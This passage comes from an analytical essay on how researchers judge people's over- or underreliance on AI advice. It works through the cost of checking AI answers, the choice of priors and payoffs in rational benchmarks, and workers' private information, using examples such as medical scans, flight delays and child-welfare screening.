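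The fourth study paid participants for each correct maze, so the checking rule can be applied to it. If the AI is wrong a fifth of the time, a perfect check is worth 0.2 cents when a correct maze pays 1 cent, and 10 cents when it pays 50. Participants in most of the studies earned $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that wage, 0.2 cents pays for less than a second of work and 10 cents pays for 30 seconds. It makes sense that people checked more when a correct maze paid 50 cents.

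Pay can't be the whole explanation, though, because people in the first three studies earned nothing extra for a correct answer. If money had been their only concern, they would have accepted every suggestion at once. Many evidently wanted to get the mazes right. Vasconcelos and colleagues report that a few enjoyed them, and checking may not be a burden for someone who enjoys mazes.

These experiments used a simulated AI with flawless explanations and a task in which every error is visible to anyone who looks. Answers from language models are harder to check, because a fluent paragraph may be mostly right and its citations may lead to long documents. *VArify* (2026), which presents a tool for checking language-model answers in food science, notes that explanations and citations can leave people with a large number of sources to review. It also cites an experiment in which even experts trusted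 wrong answers too much when they came with helpful-looking diagrams. In terms of the checking rule, the diagrams may have lowered the experts' estimate of $q$ without lowering $c$.

Fact-checking is well suited to studying this because the evidence exists and checking it mostly takes reading time. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) examines how people use evidence and AI output when they decide whether to rely on a language model's advice about a claim. In the earlier findings it describes, some explanations made the use of AI more efficient, some increased overreliance, and those that drew attention to the AI's uncertainty may have helped people notice inconsistencies. An experimenter could test directly whether the effort of checking affects reliance by keeping the claim and the evidence the same and varying only that effort, for instance by quoting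 the relevant sentence to one group and giving another a link to a forty-page report.

### Does an explanation have to verify the answer?

Fok and Weld generalized the idea of easy checking. They argue that explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either would alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They compare the maze to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are slow to find but quick to check. An example is colouring the points of a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The time needed to find a colouring can grow exponentially with the size of the network, but checking one only requires looking at each link once.

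Fok and Weld argue that a path covering 90% of the way to the exit would probably help people verify an answer almost as much as a full path, because little work remains. They also predict that a correct path can be of little help. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, the shortest path to one exit shouldn't help much, because it doesn't show that the other two are farther away. The shortest paths to all three should help.

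Lists of influential features and highlighted words rarely allow this kind of check. The AI may have a believable reason for a wrong answer, or a bad reason for a right one. In the second case, a person who notices the bad reason may reject a correct answer. Even if she doesn't reject it, she has to solve the problem from scratch, so the explanation has saved her no time.

Guo and colleagues, in their paper on the value of explanations, reply that verifiability matters only to the extent that an explanation directly reveals the true state. Their example is a summary of the AI's accuracy, and the printed warning about streaks in the previous section is the same kind of case.

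Fok and Weld could reply that such a summary is not an explanation of a recommendation, since they treat displays of accuracy and confidence as the simpler alternatives that explanations have to beat. But that reply doesn't cover the case where, in the scan example, a heat map shows that the AI based its answer on a streak. The specialist then knows that the AI has only a one-in-three chance of being right, so she rejects its answer without verifying anything. She is still wrong on 2 of the 6 artefact scans, but she gets 92 scans right overall, compared with 90 for the AI and 70 for her alone.

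Fok and Weld might call this partial verification, and they accept that an explanation can expose a fatal flaw, as when an AI diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. But if every clue that changes the odds counts as partial verification, their thesis is almost true by definition. If verification means establishing whether the answer is correct, the heat map is a counterexample. Neither objection refutes their empirical claim that explanations rarely supply such clues in the tasks researchers usually study.

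The random highlights in the hotel-review experiment don't prove Guo and colleagues right either, because people who saw them were still less accurate than the AI alone. Researchers could settle the question by telling people where an AI tends to fail, giving them no way to verify its answers, and testing whether they do better with it than either they or the AI do alone.

The cost calculation applies to both full verifications and partial clues. When the specialist cannot see artefacts, a check that catches a share $k$ of the AI's errors and never leads her to reject a right answer is worth $k$ × $2 per disagreement. A full verification is therefore worth $2, and a glance that catches one error in four is worth 50 cents. If the verification costs $3 and the glance costs 10 cents, she should glance. Designers who measure only how much an explanation reveals, or only how much effort it takes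 to use, can choose the wrong explanation.

### Sensible effort and justified belief

Levy argues that a person who has made the best use of her limited time has not necessarily reasoned rationally. He distinguishes epistemic rationality, which is believing what the evidence supports, from instrumental rationality, which is choosing good means to one's goals. Bayes' rule is a standard for belief, whereas resource rationality is a standard for means because it depends on a person's goals and on the time and effort that reasoning takes.

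Levy criticizes a group of theories in cognitive science that describe the mind as doing approximate Bayesian reasoning. According to one of them, a person who judges whether a tower of blocks will fall runs a rough physical simulation in her head. Physicists also use simulations to approximate answers they can't calculate exactly, but they run a great many and know that the result will be close. People, according to the theory, run only one or a few. In experiments, people sometimes judge a tower more likely to fall with its red blocks landing in front of the blue ones than to fall at all, which is impossible. Supporters of the theory explain this by assuming that people simulate only part of the scene to save effort. Levy replies that the judgment is still a fallacy even if this explanation is correct.

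The scan example shows how far a cheap approximation can fall short. Suppose the specialist can't see artefacts and has learned from experience that the AI is right in 25 of 30 disagreements. Instead of working out the odds, she recalls one past disagreement at random and does what would have been right then. She follows the AI five times out of six and can expect to get

$$30 \times \left[\left(\tfrac{5}{6}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{6}\right)^2\right] \approx 21.7$$

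disagreements right. If she recalls three and goes with the majority, she gets about 23.5. Someone who always follows the AI gets 25. Recalling a single case might be the best method if memory were very slow and she had no simpler rule, but it is a poor approximation to Bayesian reasoning.

Levy considers two ways of using resource rationality as a norm. The first is as a more lenient standard for everyday thinking, while the Bayesian standard still applies where it matters, as in science. He has no major objection to this. The second is as a full replacement for the Bayesian standard, which he rejects because it would confuse what is worth finding out with what the evidence supports.

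The checking calculation still holds, because the rational benchmark was always a standard for actions as well as beliefs. A radiologist who skips a $3 check has chosen well given her payoffs. But she should still give the AI's answer only an 83% chance of being right, and she would be wrong to write in her report that she had confirmed it. The more demanding standard also applies to whoever estimates the AI's error rate, since everyone else uses that estimate to decide whether to check.

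### Measuring the cost

A standard that counts effort is weak because researchers rarely measure the effort, so they can explain almost any behaviour by assuming a suitable value for it. If the specialist who can't see artefacts accepts everything, they can say she values the effort of checking at more than $2, and if she checks everything, they can say she values it at less. When artefacts are visible, checking the clean scans and skipping the artefact scans seems harder to excuse. A check is worth eight times as much on the artefact scans, so no single value for effort could justify that choice. But a defender could say that artefact scans take longer to check, and nobody could refute this without measuring the effort.

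The account of earlier work by Vasconcelos and colleagues, who ran the maze experiments, has this weakness. They suggest that explanations failed to reduce overreliance in Bansal and colleagues' experiments because judging the tone of a review was too easy, and because the explanations for the law school questions were too hard to follow. Both suggestions are plausible, but nobody had measured how hard the reviews were to judge or how hard the explanations were to follow. Vasconcelos and colleagues also discuss a study in which people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them stop and think. In one place they suggest that this made the task harder, and in another that it made relying on the AI harder.

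One approach is to infer people's limits from their behaviour. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026), in *More Than Irrational*, simulated an agent that had to look at an object in one room of a maze, remember it, then walk to the matching exit. The agent planned well but could forget what it had seen. When it had a 40% chance of forgetting at each step, it learned to look at the object for longer. At 70% it went back to look again, and with no memory at all it picked an exit at random. The researchers' method could infer how forgetful the agent was from no more than 100 steps of its behaviour.

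This shows that a method can recover limits from behaviour under favourable conditions. Zhu and colleagues specified what kind of limit the method should look for and how the maze worked, and they generated the behaviour with the same model they used to interpret it. A radiologist who goes back to a scan may have forgotten what she saw, or she may be cautious or bored, and we may not be able to tell which from her behaviour alone.

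To make the standard testable, researchers have to measure the cost of checking separately from the behaviour they want to judge. Suppose they find that a check costs the specialist $3, and the AI is wrong in one out of six disagreements. She should then start checking when a correct decision is worth more than $18. If they raise that value to $24 and she still accepts everything, she is relying on the AI too much by the bounded standard, even after allowing for the effort of checking.

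They should also ask her how often she thinks the AI is wrong. If she thinks it is wrong in only 5% of disagreements, a check will seem worth 60 cents to her, and she will skip one that costs $1 even though it is really worth $2. Because she has misjudged the AI, an accurate figure for its error rate might help her more than an easier way to check.

The fifth maze study measured how much pay people would give up for an explanation. Participants chose repeatedly between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving it with an explanation for fewer. The lower offer started at 50 credits, then moved up or down depending on their choices. A highlighted path was worth about 19 credits (roughly 2 cents) more to them than written directions.

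However, that price doesn't only reflect how much people wanted to avoid effort. Participants earned credits for correct answers, so they may have paid for the explanation partly to improve their chances of winning. An experimenter could remove this motive by paying the same for right and wrong answers and making sure that everyone still carries out the check. The published formula for adjusting the offers also seems faulty, because someone who took the explanation every time would have ended at about 33 credits instead of close to zero. The researchers linked these prices to overreliance only by comparing them with results from the earlier studies, which tested other people, so the comparison doesn't show that the people who valued explanations most also checked more.

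A newer problem with online experiments is that participants may hand the work to a chatbot. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested language models on the tedious tasks that researchers use to measure human effort. Some models did much better than others, but every model cost only a small fraction of what a person would usually be paid for the same work. Participants therefore have a reason to use one, and researchers trying to measure the effort of careful checking may instead be measuring the effort of pasting text into another window. Supervised sessions, or records of how long professionals take to check real cases, would be more trustworthy, though time alone doesn't capture how tiring the work is.

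Even a well-measured cost of checking is specific to one person in one job. A check that isn't worth $3 to the radiologist may be worth far more to the patient whose tumour she misses, or to the hospital held responsible for the miss. The hospital also affects this cost. If a check costs $3 mainly because she has too many scans to read, a lighter workload might reduce it to $1, and accepting the AI's answer unchecked would no longer be her best choice.

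## Whose prior and whose information the benchmark uses

The rational agent knows how common each state is before it looks at a case. A person may estimate these frequencies differently, so a choice that is right under her prior can be wrong under the researcher's.

Suppose an AI raises an alarm on 90% of the scans that show a disease and on 10% of those that don't. An alarm is nine times as likely when the disease is present, so by Bayes' rule it multiplies the odds of disease by nine. The resulting probability depends on how common the disease was to begin with:

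| Share of scans with the disease | Probability of disease after an alarm |
|---|---|
| 1% | 8% |
| 5% | 32% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 20% | 69% |
| 50% | 90% |

In a clinic where 1% of patients have the disease, a clinician who calls a flagged scan healthy is right 92% of the time. But researchers often test an AI on an *enriched* set, in which disease is much more common than among ordinary patients, because at 1% prevalence they would need about 1,000 scans to get 10 that show the disease. If half of the scans in the set show it, someone who calls a flagged scan healthy is wrong 90% of the time.

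Suppose a clinician takes such a test and assumes that the disease is as rare as it is at work. She has only the AI's output, and each correct answer earns a point. With a prior of 1%, she should call every scan healthy, even when the AI raises an alarm. In her clinic, this makes her right about 99% of patients, compared with 90% if she always followed the AI. On 100 scans from the enriched set, she gets 50 right, and someone who always follows the AI gets 90. The researchers will conclude that she got 40 fewer scans right because she underrelied on the AI, although she treated the alarms as she should at work.

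Whether those 40 scans are her mistake depends on whether the researchers told her that half of the scans showed disease. If they did, she ignored a relevant fact. If they didn't, they judged her by a number that only they knew.

Something similar may have affected the hotel-review experiment. Half of the reviews were fake, according to Guo and colleagues. Suppose a participant expected only one review in 20 to be fake and believed that the AI correctly classified 87% of fake reviews and 87% of genuine ones. When the AI called a review fake, she should have put the chance that it was fake at 26% and rejected the verdict. Some of the underreliance may therefore have been a sensible response to a wrong guess about the share of fakes.

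### What the researchers told participants

In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2025), the published version of their 2024 paper, Hullman, Kale and Hartline propose that in such cases researchers may attribute a shortfall to bias only if they gave participants the information a rational agent would need to find the best choice, since people can't be called biased for lacking information they weren't given.

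Hullman and colleagues checked how often researchers meet this condition, using 46 studies from an existing survey of experiments on AI-assisted decisions. The studies all appeared at computing or computational linguistics conferences between 2018 and 2021.

| | Studies |
|---|---|
| Sampled | 46 |
| Covered only perceptions or tastes, such as reactions to recommended music | 7 |
| Judged human decisions | 39 |
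| Of these 39: | |
| Gave enough information in every condition | 7 |
| Gave enough information in some conditions | 3 |
| Did not give enough information | 25 |
| Reported too little detail to tell | 4 |

All 39 studies drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, such as relying on the AI too much or too little. Only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information to find the best choice in at least one condition. Even if the 4 studies where this was unclear gave enough information in every condition, 28 of the 39 (72%) had at least one condition in which participants could not have worked out the best choice.

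The 3 studies that gave enough information only in some conditions also compared groups without allowing for differences in what they knew, so a group may have done worse because of its instructions. Other studies gave participants information that was wrong for the task, most often by stating the AI's accuracy on other data and then showing cases on which its accuracy was different. Participants who also learned the right answer after each case received evidence that contradicted their instructions.

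The exact counts involve some judgement. Two of the researchers divided the studies between them and discussed only the difficult ones, so how often they would have agreed is unknown. When Jessica Hullman described an earlier version of the review on her blog, the count was 6 out of 35, with 11 studies set aside as outside its scope. By either count, a large majority of the studies fail the test, and the later experiments described so far don't suggest that the problem has gone away.

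### A confidence score that doesn't settle the choice

Participants can lack the necessary information even when they seem to have plenty. Hullman and colleagues illustrate this with an imagined experiment in which 500 people each decide whether to book 20 flights. For each flight, participants see its features, an AI's prediction of whether it will be late, and "the model's confidence in its prediction", a number between 50% and 100%. Half of them also see how the features contributed to the prediction. The researchers tell participants that the AI predicts 80% of the flights correctly, but not how many flights are late.

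Each participant starts with $10 and loses 50 cents for every late flight she books and every on-time flight she turns down. People who see explanations follow wrong advice more often than people who don't, and the researchers conclude that explanations promote overreliance.

With equal costs for both errors, a participant should book whenever a delay is less than 50% likely. If the AI predicts a delay with 80% confidence, it seems obvious that she should not book. But the confidence score may be right only on average over both kinds of prediction. Here are two sets of 100 flights, all displayed with a confidence of 80%:

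| | 16 flights are late | 32 flights are late |
|---|---|---|
| AI predicts a delay | Right on 8 of 20 | Right on 16 of 20 |
| AI predicts no delay | Right on 72 of 80 | Right on 64 of 80 |
| Right overall | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Best choice when the AI predicts a delay | Book | Don't book |

The display is the same and the stated confidence is accurate in both cases, but the best choice depends on how common delays are, which the researchers left out. A participant who books against the AI's advice may be ignoring it, or may be reasonably assuming that most flights are on time.

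Hullman and colleagues describe the problem slightly differently, saying that the score gives the probability of a correct prediction given the flight's features, but not given the prediction as well. That alone would do no harm if the features determined the AI's prediction. The difficulty arises when the score only averages over groups of flights, as confidence scores usually do in practice, and participants can't tell from the phrase "confidence in its prediction" which kind of score they are seeing.

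The researchers could easily fix this by stating how often the AI is right when it predicts a delay for flights like this one and, separately, how often it is right when it predicts no delay. Participants would then have the posterior and would not need the prior. Alternatively, the researchers could show a sample of past flights with their predictions and outcomes. The rational agent would then have to learn from the same sample, which would lower the benchmark.

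Without such a remedy, researchers who assigned explanations at random can still conclude that the explanations caused people to follow wrong advice more often, but they can't conclude that people decided badly.

### Is it more realistic to leave the prior out?

Some researchers leave out information on purpose. People making real decisions aren't told the prior probability that a defendant will be rearrested, so an experiment that omits it can seem more realistic. Hullman replies on her blog that people have different goals and beliefs in an experiment than they have elsewhere. If researchers omit information, each participant guesses it in her own way, and there is no reason to expect decisions based on this mixture of guesses to resemble real ones.

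This answer is good for online volunteers who have never had to predict a rearrest. It is less convincing for professionals, whose priors come from years of work and are part of what a hospital wants to study. To learn how its clinicians use those priors, the hospital needs a case mix like the one they see at work. If it uses an enriched test set without telling them, priors that are accurate at work will be wrong for the test.

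Performance-based pay also raises an ethical concern, because participants who happen to share the researchers' beliefs earn more than those who don't, even if both groups reason equally well. Hullman and colleagues compare this to crdowdsourced work in which an instruction has several sensible readings but workers are paid for only one of them.

In their reanalysis of the hotel reviews, Guo and colleagues, who support the standard, compared people with an agent that knew how accurate the AI was, but only some participants had received any accuracy figure. The finding that the others relied on the AI too little correctly describes the payoff they lost. Under the rule that Hullman and her co-authors propose, it can't also show that those participants used their information badly.

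### What the worker knows and the model does not

In all of these cases, the person knows less than the researcher, but at work the person often knows more. Since 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania has used a tool that helps staff decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. As *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) explains, the county keeps hundreds of pieces of administrative data on the people involved in a report, including criminal records and earlier contact with child welfare services. The tool condenses these into one score for the risk to the children over the following months. The hotline worker can look at the same data and also knows what the caller said.

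The county meant the score to help most when the call leaves the risk unclear, though its guidelines strongly encourage an investigation when the score is among the highest. A worker who disregards a low score may have heard about an injury that isn't in any database. An analyst who has only the administrative data will think she rejected good advice for no reason.

*Better Together?* (2025) describes a field experiment at a child welfare agency where knowledge was similarly divided. The algorithm scored each child from the household's history, while workers also had the new report. The researchers searched workers' discussion notes for words such as "sibling" and "custody" and for references to time, and found that access to the algorithm changed what workers wrote about. They had expected workers with the scores to pay more attention to changes in a child's circumstances, since the algorithm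 had already accounted for the history. If workers did this, the tool affects which private information they look for as well as how they use it.

Workers can also disagree with a score because they are judging a different outcome. The Allegheny tool predicts long-term risk, while workers concentrate on whether a child is safe now. In interviews described in *Towards a Learner-Centered Explainable AI* (2022), workers were unsure how to combine the two and had had little chance to learn how the tool worked. A worwho judges immediate safety well can look wrong when an analyst checks her decisions against what happened months later. The analyst is then using a different state of the world from the one the worker was trying to predict, and more information about the call would not remove the discrepancy.

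### Using people's decisions as a proxy

An invented example shows how much private information can matter. Suppose 100 reports all have the same risk score, and that 20 of the children will come to harm unless someone investigates. The calls differ:

| What the caller described | Reports | Children who would come to harm | The worker's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear signs of danger | 10 | 9 | Investigate |
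| Something worrying but vague | 15 | 6 | Investigate |
| Nothing alarming | 75 | 5 | Don't investigate |

A decision counts as right if the worker investigates a child who would come to harm or leaves alone one who would not. An agent that sees only the score assigns every child a 20% risk, investigates none of them and is right 80 times. The worker is right 9 + 6 + 70 = 85 times. She beats a benchmark that is supposed to be an upper limit, because that limit applies only to people who have nothing but the score.

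In their paper on the value of explanations, Guo and colleagues propose a repair. The analyst doesn't know what the worker heard but does know what she decided, and her decision reflects what she heard. So the analyst gives the rational agent both the model's inputs, $X_{AI}$, and the decisions that people made without the explanation, $A^H$. If

$$R_{X_{AI} \cup A^H} > R_{X_{AI}}$$

then people's decisions contain something useful that the model's inputs lack, and the left-hand side becomes the new benchmark. In the example, 15 of the 25 children that the worker chose to investigate would come to harm, or 60%, compared with 5 of the other 75. The agent therefore copies her decisions and is also right 85 times. The benchmark has risen from 80 to 85, and the analyst has learned that the worker knows something without having to know what it is.

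The idea assumes, as Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) state in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, that any information people use should show up in their decisions. They therefore use people's decisions to find out what an AI could add. In an online experiment, decisions improved more when the AI's predictions held more information that people's own decisions lacked. They also improved more when people saw a standard explanation together with one designed to point out such information than when they saw the standard explanation alone. So people's decisions show enough about what they know to help designers choose a model or an explanation.

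A worker's yes-or-no answers don't reveal enough to show how well she used what she knew. An agent that had heard the calls would investigate the 10 children with clear signs of danger and leave alone the 15 in the vague cases, whose risk is only 40%. It would be right 9 + 9 + 70 = 88 times. The worker gets 3 fewer right because she treats both kinds of call alike. An agent that sees only her answers can't tell the two kinds apart, so the repaired benchmark is 85, the same as her score, and the 3 lost decisions don't count against her.

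This is a particular problem when evaluating an explanation. Suppose a new display prompts the worker to ask how specific the caller's account is, and she stops investigating the vague cases. She is then right 88 times, 3 more than the repaired benchmark's maximum. Her earlier decisions could not reveal information she had but wasn't using, and an explanation is meant to get people to use such information.

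A more detailed answer reveals more. If the worker had given a probability of harm for each child, such as 90%, 40% and 7% for the three kinds of call, the agent could have told the calls apart and reached 88. Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities partly for this reason, as long as a proper scoring rule rewards honest ones. The method Guo, Wu and colleagues use can accept free text, such as radiology reports, in place of a single decision. A child welfare agency's discussion notes may likewise distinguish a clear account of an injury from a vague worry when its record of decisions shows only that both were investigated.

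The two benchmarks can also be equal even when the worker has private information. Suppose that only 10 of the 25 children she investigates would come to harm. The agent would then leave all 25 alone, just as it does without her decisions, and the benchmarks would be equal. Her decisions would still be informative, since 40% of the children she investigates would come to harm, compared with 13% of the other 75, but not informative enough to change the best action at these payoffs.

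Pooling many workers' decisions makes each decision even less informative. One worker may investigate only when the danger is clear, while another investigates anything worrying, so a "yes" from the first is much stronger evidence than a "yes" from the second. The agent can account for this if it knows who made each decision, but the analyst then needs enough past decisions from each worker to estimate how strong that worker's "yes" is as evidence.

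### A benchmark that has memorised the answers

Even when the analyst has all the relevant information, someone still has to estimate how it relates to the outcomes. This was easy in the example of the specialist and the 100 scans because the disagreements differed only in the artefact. Real scans differ in many ways, and an agent that treats each scan as a separate signal memorises the outcomes.

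The benchmark then depends on how the analyst groups the 30 disagreements between the specialist and the AI:

| Grouping of the disagreements | Number of groups | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| All together | 1 | 90 |
| By whether an artefact is visible | 2 | 92 |
| Each scan by itself | 30 | 95 |

An agent that has memorised the outcomes follows the AI in exactly the cases where the AI is right. An analyst who uses this agent as the benchmark is therefore grading by outcome, while appearing to use the rational standard.

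This changes how the analyst judges real people. The reader who follows the AI except when she sees an artefact makes the best choice every time and gets 92 right. She falls 3 scans short of the memorised benchmark, so the analyst would report a reliance loss of 0.2 and a discrimination loss of 0.4, although both are due entirely to bad luck.

The remedy, as in the X-ray study, is to group similar cases and test the groups on held-back data. Guo and colleagues accept a grouping only if the agent's average payoff is less than 0.01 higher on the data used for the estimates than on the held-back data. They try many numbers of groups, for example from 50 to 500, and keep the acceptable grouping with the highest payoff.

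Their earlier paper on measuring reliance treats the memorised figure as an upper bound on the true benchmark and the grouped figure as a lower bound. The grouped figure is a lower bound because an agent that knew the true probabilities could always ignore the differences within a group, but would never do better by doing so. The grouped figure is more credible because it has to work on cases that weren't used in the estimate, but its quality depends on the grouping. An analyst who sorted the disagreements by the patient's age would probably miss the artefacts, get a benchmark of 90, and conclude that the specialist had nothing to gain from looking at individual scans.

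Some conclusions hold whichever way the benchmark is estimated. For the hotel reviews, even the memorised benchmark was only slightly higher than the result of always following the AI, so no other grouping could reveal much more room for improvement. For the law school questions, people still fell considerably short of the benchmark when Guo and colleagues grouped the cases. They report that all their conclusions held under both methods. This supports claims about which loss is larger, but not precise claims about the size of either loss. If researchers published both bounds, readers could see how much of a reported loss depends on the estimate.

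Guo and colleagues point out a further difficulty with grouping. The agent sees only which group a scan belongs to, while a radiologist sees the scan itself, so she may notice a detail that the grouping erased and beat the benchmark. To keep the benchmark a true upper limit, they recommend that people in experiments see the grouped cases, as the agent does, but it is hard to imagine what that would mean for a radiologist. They mention overlaying a cluster of images to make a composite, but add that even this would not be enough if the AI's prediction and explanation still came from the original image.

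They also could not follow the recommendation for the older experiments they reanalysed, because participants had read complete reviews. So if a participant scores higher than a grouped benchmark, the most likely explanations are luck and a grouping that is too coarse. Consistently higher scores over many cases would suggest that the grouping is too coarse.

Guo, Wu and colleagues avoid groups by training an algorithm to predict the outcome from the signals and treating its predictions as the agent's beliefs. They warn that analysts must test the algorithm on fresh data and check that its probabilities are accurate, and they compare results from three kinds of algorithm. The benchmark then depends on how good the algorithm is, so a better one could raise the benchmark and increase a radiologist's measured loss even if she reads scans the same way.

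### When reasonable people hold different priors

A laboratory study has a correct prior, because the researchers chose the cases and can count them. In a clinic, a disease may be spreading, or the hospital may have started to admit a different kind of patient. Two competent specialists can then disagree about how common the disease will be next month, and no one can yet say which is right. Researchers have three main ways to handle this.

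The simplest approach is to *supply a prior*. If the researchers tell the clinician in the opening example that half of the scans show disease, and she still calls every flagged scan healthy, she is responsible for the 40 scans she loses. Supplying a prior also gives everyone the same problem, so their results are comparable. Hullman and colleagues suggest presenting the information in an easily absorbed form, such as a sequence of cases, and checking afterwards what people believe, because they may not believe an instruction that contradicts their experience. Sometimes they are right not to. In the dengue experiment, for example, the instructions did not fit the patients that people then judged.

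Supplying a prior is the best way to test whether people can use a given piece of information. It reveals little about the priors they use at work, and in the field it resolves any disagreement between their prior and the researcher's in the researcher's favor.

*Eliciting* the prior means asking each person for her own. If the clinician says that she expects 1 scan in 100 to show disease, refusing to act on an alarm is her best choice given that belief. The researchers can then attribute all 40 lost scans to her prior, the first of the four losses described earlier, rather than to how she interprets an alarm. She needs to be told the actual rate of disease, but she doesn't need training in how to use the AI.

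The drawback of judging people by their own priors is that a low enough prior can justify any refusal to follow the AI. Researchers should therefore ask participants for their priors before showing them any cases, and reward accurate answers with a proper scoring rule. They should also assess whether people's choices fit their priors separately from whether those priors are accurate. If a clinician expects 1% of her patients to have a disease and 100 of the next 1,000 turn out to have it, her choices may have been consistent with her prior, but that prior was far too low.

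The benchmark's prior can also go out of date during an experiment. Participants who learn the result after each case will revise their priors, as a rational agent would. A clinician who has seen disease in 5 of the first 10 scans has good reason to suspect that it is more common in these patients than in ordinary ones. Researchers have to update the benchmark as she learns, or they will judge her later decisions by the beliefs she started with.

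The remaining option is to *report results over a range of priors*. An alarm multiplies the odds of disease by nine, so if each correct answer earns one point, the best choice after an alarm changes at a prior of 10%. If one specialist puts the prevalence at 1% and another at 5%, they disagree about how worrying an alarm is, but both should call the scan healthy if they have no other evidence. A clinician who does the opposite has chosen badly by either prior. If the specialists' estimates are 5% and 20%, they should make opposite choices. Researchers should then report that the answer depends on whether the prevalence is above 10%, and should not accuse anyone of overreliance or underreliance. Readers can judge the choice using their own estimate of the prevalence.

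When it is unclear how bad each kind of error is, Guo and colleagues calculate an explanation's value across a range of payoff functions and report the lowest value. But they fix the prior at the frequencies in the data. Varying the prior too would be easy for a disease that is either present or absent, because doubling the prior odds of disease affects the best choice in the same way as doubling the loss from a missed case.

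Using a range of priors avoids having to choose one person's prior, but someone must still decide how wide the range should be. If it runs from almost 0% to almost 100%, hardly any choice is wrong under every prior in the range. The method is useful only when evidence, such as the hospital's records from previous years, rules out the extremes.

Disagreement about priors also matters more for some comparisons than for others. Suppose the hospital is choosing between the AI from the opening example, which detects 90% of disease and raises false alarms on 10% of healthy scans, and a cheaper one with rates of 80% and 20%. Reversing one in eight of the first AI's verdicts at random would reproduce the second AI's rates. By Blackwell's theorem, the first AI's verdicts are therefore at least as valuable for any prevalence and any payoffs, so the two specialists can agree on this comparison without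 settling their dispute.

A third AI might detect 99% of disease but raise false alarms on 30% of healthy scans. Neither it nor the first AI can imitate the other. Used alone, the first AI gives more correct answers when half of the patients have the disease (90% versus 84.5%), but the third gives more when four in five have it (93% versus 90%). To choose between them, the hospital first has to find out how common the disease is among the patients whose scans the AI will read.

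## Which payoffs the benchmark counts

Two people who agree on every probability can still disagree about the best choice, because they may not mind the two kinds of error equally. The traveller in the flight example of Hullman and colleagues shows how much depends on this. As a reminder, her payoffs are:

| | The flight is on time | The flight is late |
|---|---|---|
| She books | 0.5 | −1 |
| She doesn't book | −0.5 | 0.8 |

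If the flight is on time, turning it down leaves her 1 point worse off than booking it. If it is late, booking it leaves her 1.8 points worse off than turning it down. With a probability $p$ of delay, she should therefore book as long as

$$1.8\,p < 1 \times (1-p), \quad\text{so}\quad p < \frac{1}{2.8} \approx 36\%$$

Her best choice depends only on the ratio between the losses from the two errors. Adding a point to both payoffs in the "late" column would raise her expected payoff but wouldn't change the threshold.

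In the version where either error costs her 50 cents, the threshold is 50%. Suppose she faces 100 flights, each with a 40% chance of delay:

| | Delay-averse rule | Equal-cost rule |
|---|---|---|
| She books them all | −10 points | −$20 |
| She books none | +2 points | −$30 |

Suppose an AI predicts with 60% confidence that each flight will be on time. She underrelies on the AI by the equal-cost rule if she turns the flights down, and overrelies on it by the delay-averse rule if she books them. The probabilities are the same under both rules, so data on flights can't settle which verdict is right.

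### Paying people by one rule and judging them by another

Experimenters often use two payoff rules without noticing it, one to pay participants and another to judge their decisions. Of the 39 studies in their review that judged people's decisions, Hullman and colleagues found only 7 that used the same rule for both. Another 25 used different rules, 1 used the same rule in at least one of its experiments, and 6 gave too little detail to tell. In 14 of the 39, participants earned a flat reward that did not depend on how good their answers were. (The published counts for flat pay add up to only 38.)

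A mismatch can make a sensible answer look biased. Suppose the delay-averse rule determines the traveller's pay, and she turns down all 100 flights. This is her best choice, but researchers who count only correct answers will find that she judged 40 flights correctly and the AI judged 60 correctly. They may conclude that she distrusts the AI or exaggerates the risk of delay, even if she takes its 60% figure at face value.

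With flat pay, participants earn the same whatever they answer, so they have to guess what the researchers want. One may try to be accurate, another to avoid delays no matter what, and a third to finish quickly. Hullman and colleagues recommend telling participants the scoring rule even when it doesn't affect their pay.

Matching the pay to the score doesn't guarantee that people will try hard, because the gain from trying may be tiny. If the specialist in the scan example earned 10 cents for each correct answer, she would make only 20 cents more over 100 scans by using the artefacts perfectly than by copying the AI. Hullman and colleagues make this point in reply to researchers who doubt that money motivates participants. In some experiments, participants had little to gain from the information.

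Researchers can avoid the mismatch by asking for probabilities, provided that they pay by a proper scoring rule. Suppose the traveller believes that a delay is 40% likely. If she loses the square of the difference between her stated probability and what happens (1 for a delay, 0 for none), her expected loss is smallest when she says 40%. The researchers can then work out what she should do under any payoffs they like. Under a rule that isn't proper, they can't. If her pay simply rises in proportion to the probability she gave to what happened, stating a probability $r$ of delay earns her on average

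$$0.4\,r + 0.6\,(1-r) = 0.6 - 0.2\,r$$

so she does best to say 0%. Researchers who took that answer literally would think her wildly overconfident.

A rule that researchers apply consistently can still be the wrong one for their question. Hullman and colleagues imagine an experiment on displays of election forecasts. Participants say whether they would vote in each of ten elections, and earn 25 cents whenever their candidate wins a simulated election in which their own vote doesn't count. Voting neither costs nor earns them anything, so no choice is better than any other. If the researchers charge 25 cents for voting and explain the simulation properly, the best choice is never to vote, and the number of votes will mostly measure how many people misunderstood the task. Outside the laboratory, people vote for reasons that the experiment's payoffs leave out, such as wanting to feel like good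 citizens.

### Payoffs missing from the score

A benchmark that leaves out something decision-makers care about can make good decisions look like mistakes. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) call this omitted-payoff bias in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*. They studied New York City judges, who decide whether defendants wait for trial at home or in jail. State law requires these judges to consider only whether a defendant will fail to appear in court.

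Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court, using records of 758,027 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. They then simulated a policy of releasing defendants in order of predicted risk. At the judges' release rate, the policy would have cut failures to appear by about 25%. With the same rate of failures, it could have jailed about 42% fewer people. Because no one can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, the simulation estimates their behaviour from that of similar defendants who were released.

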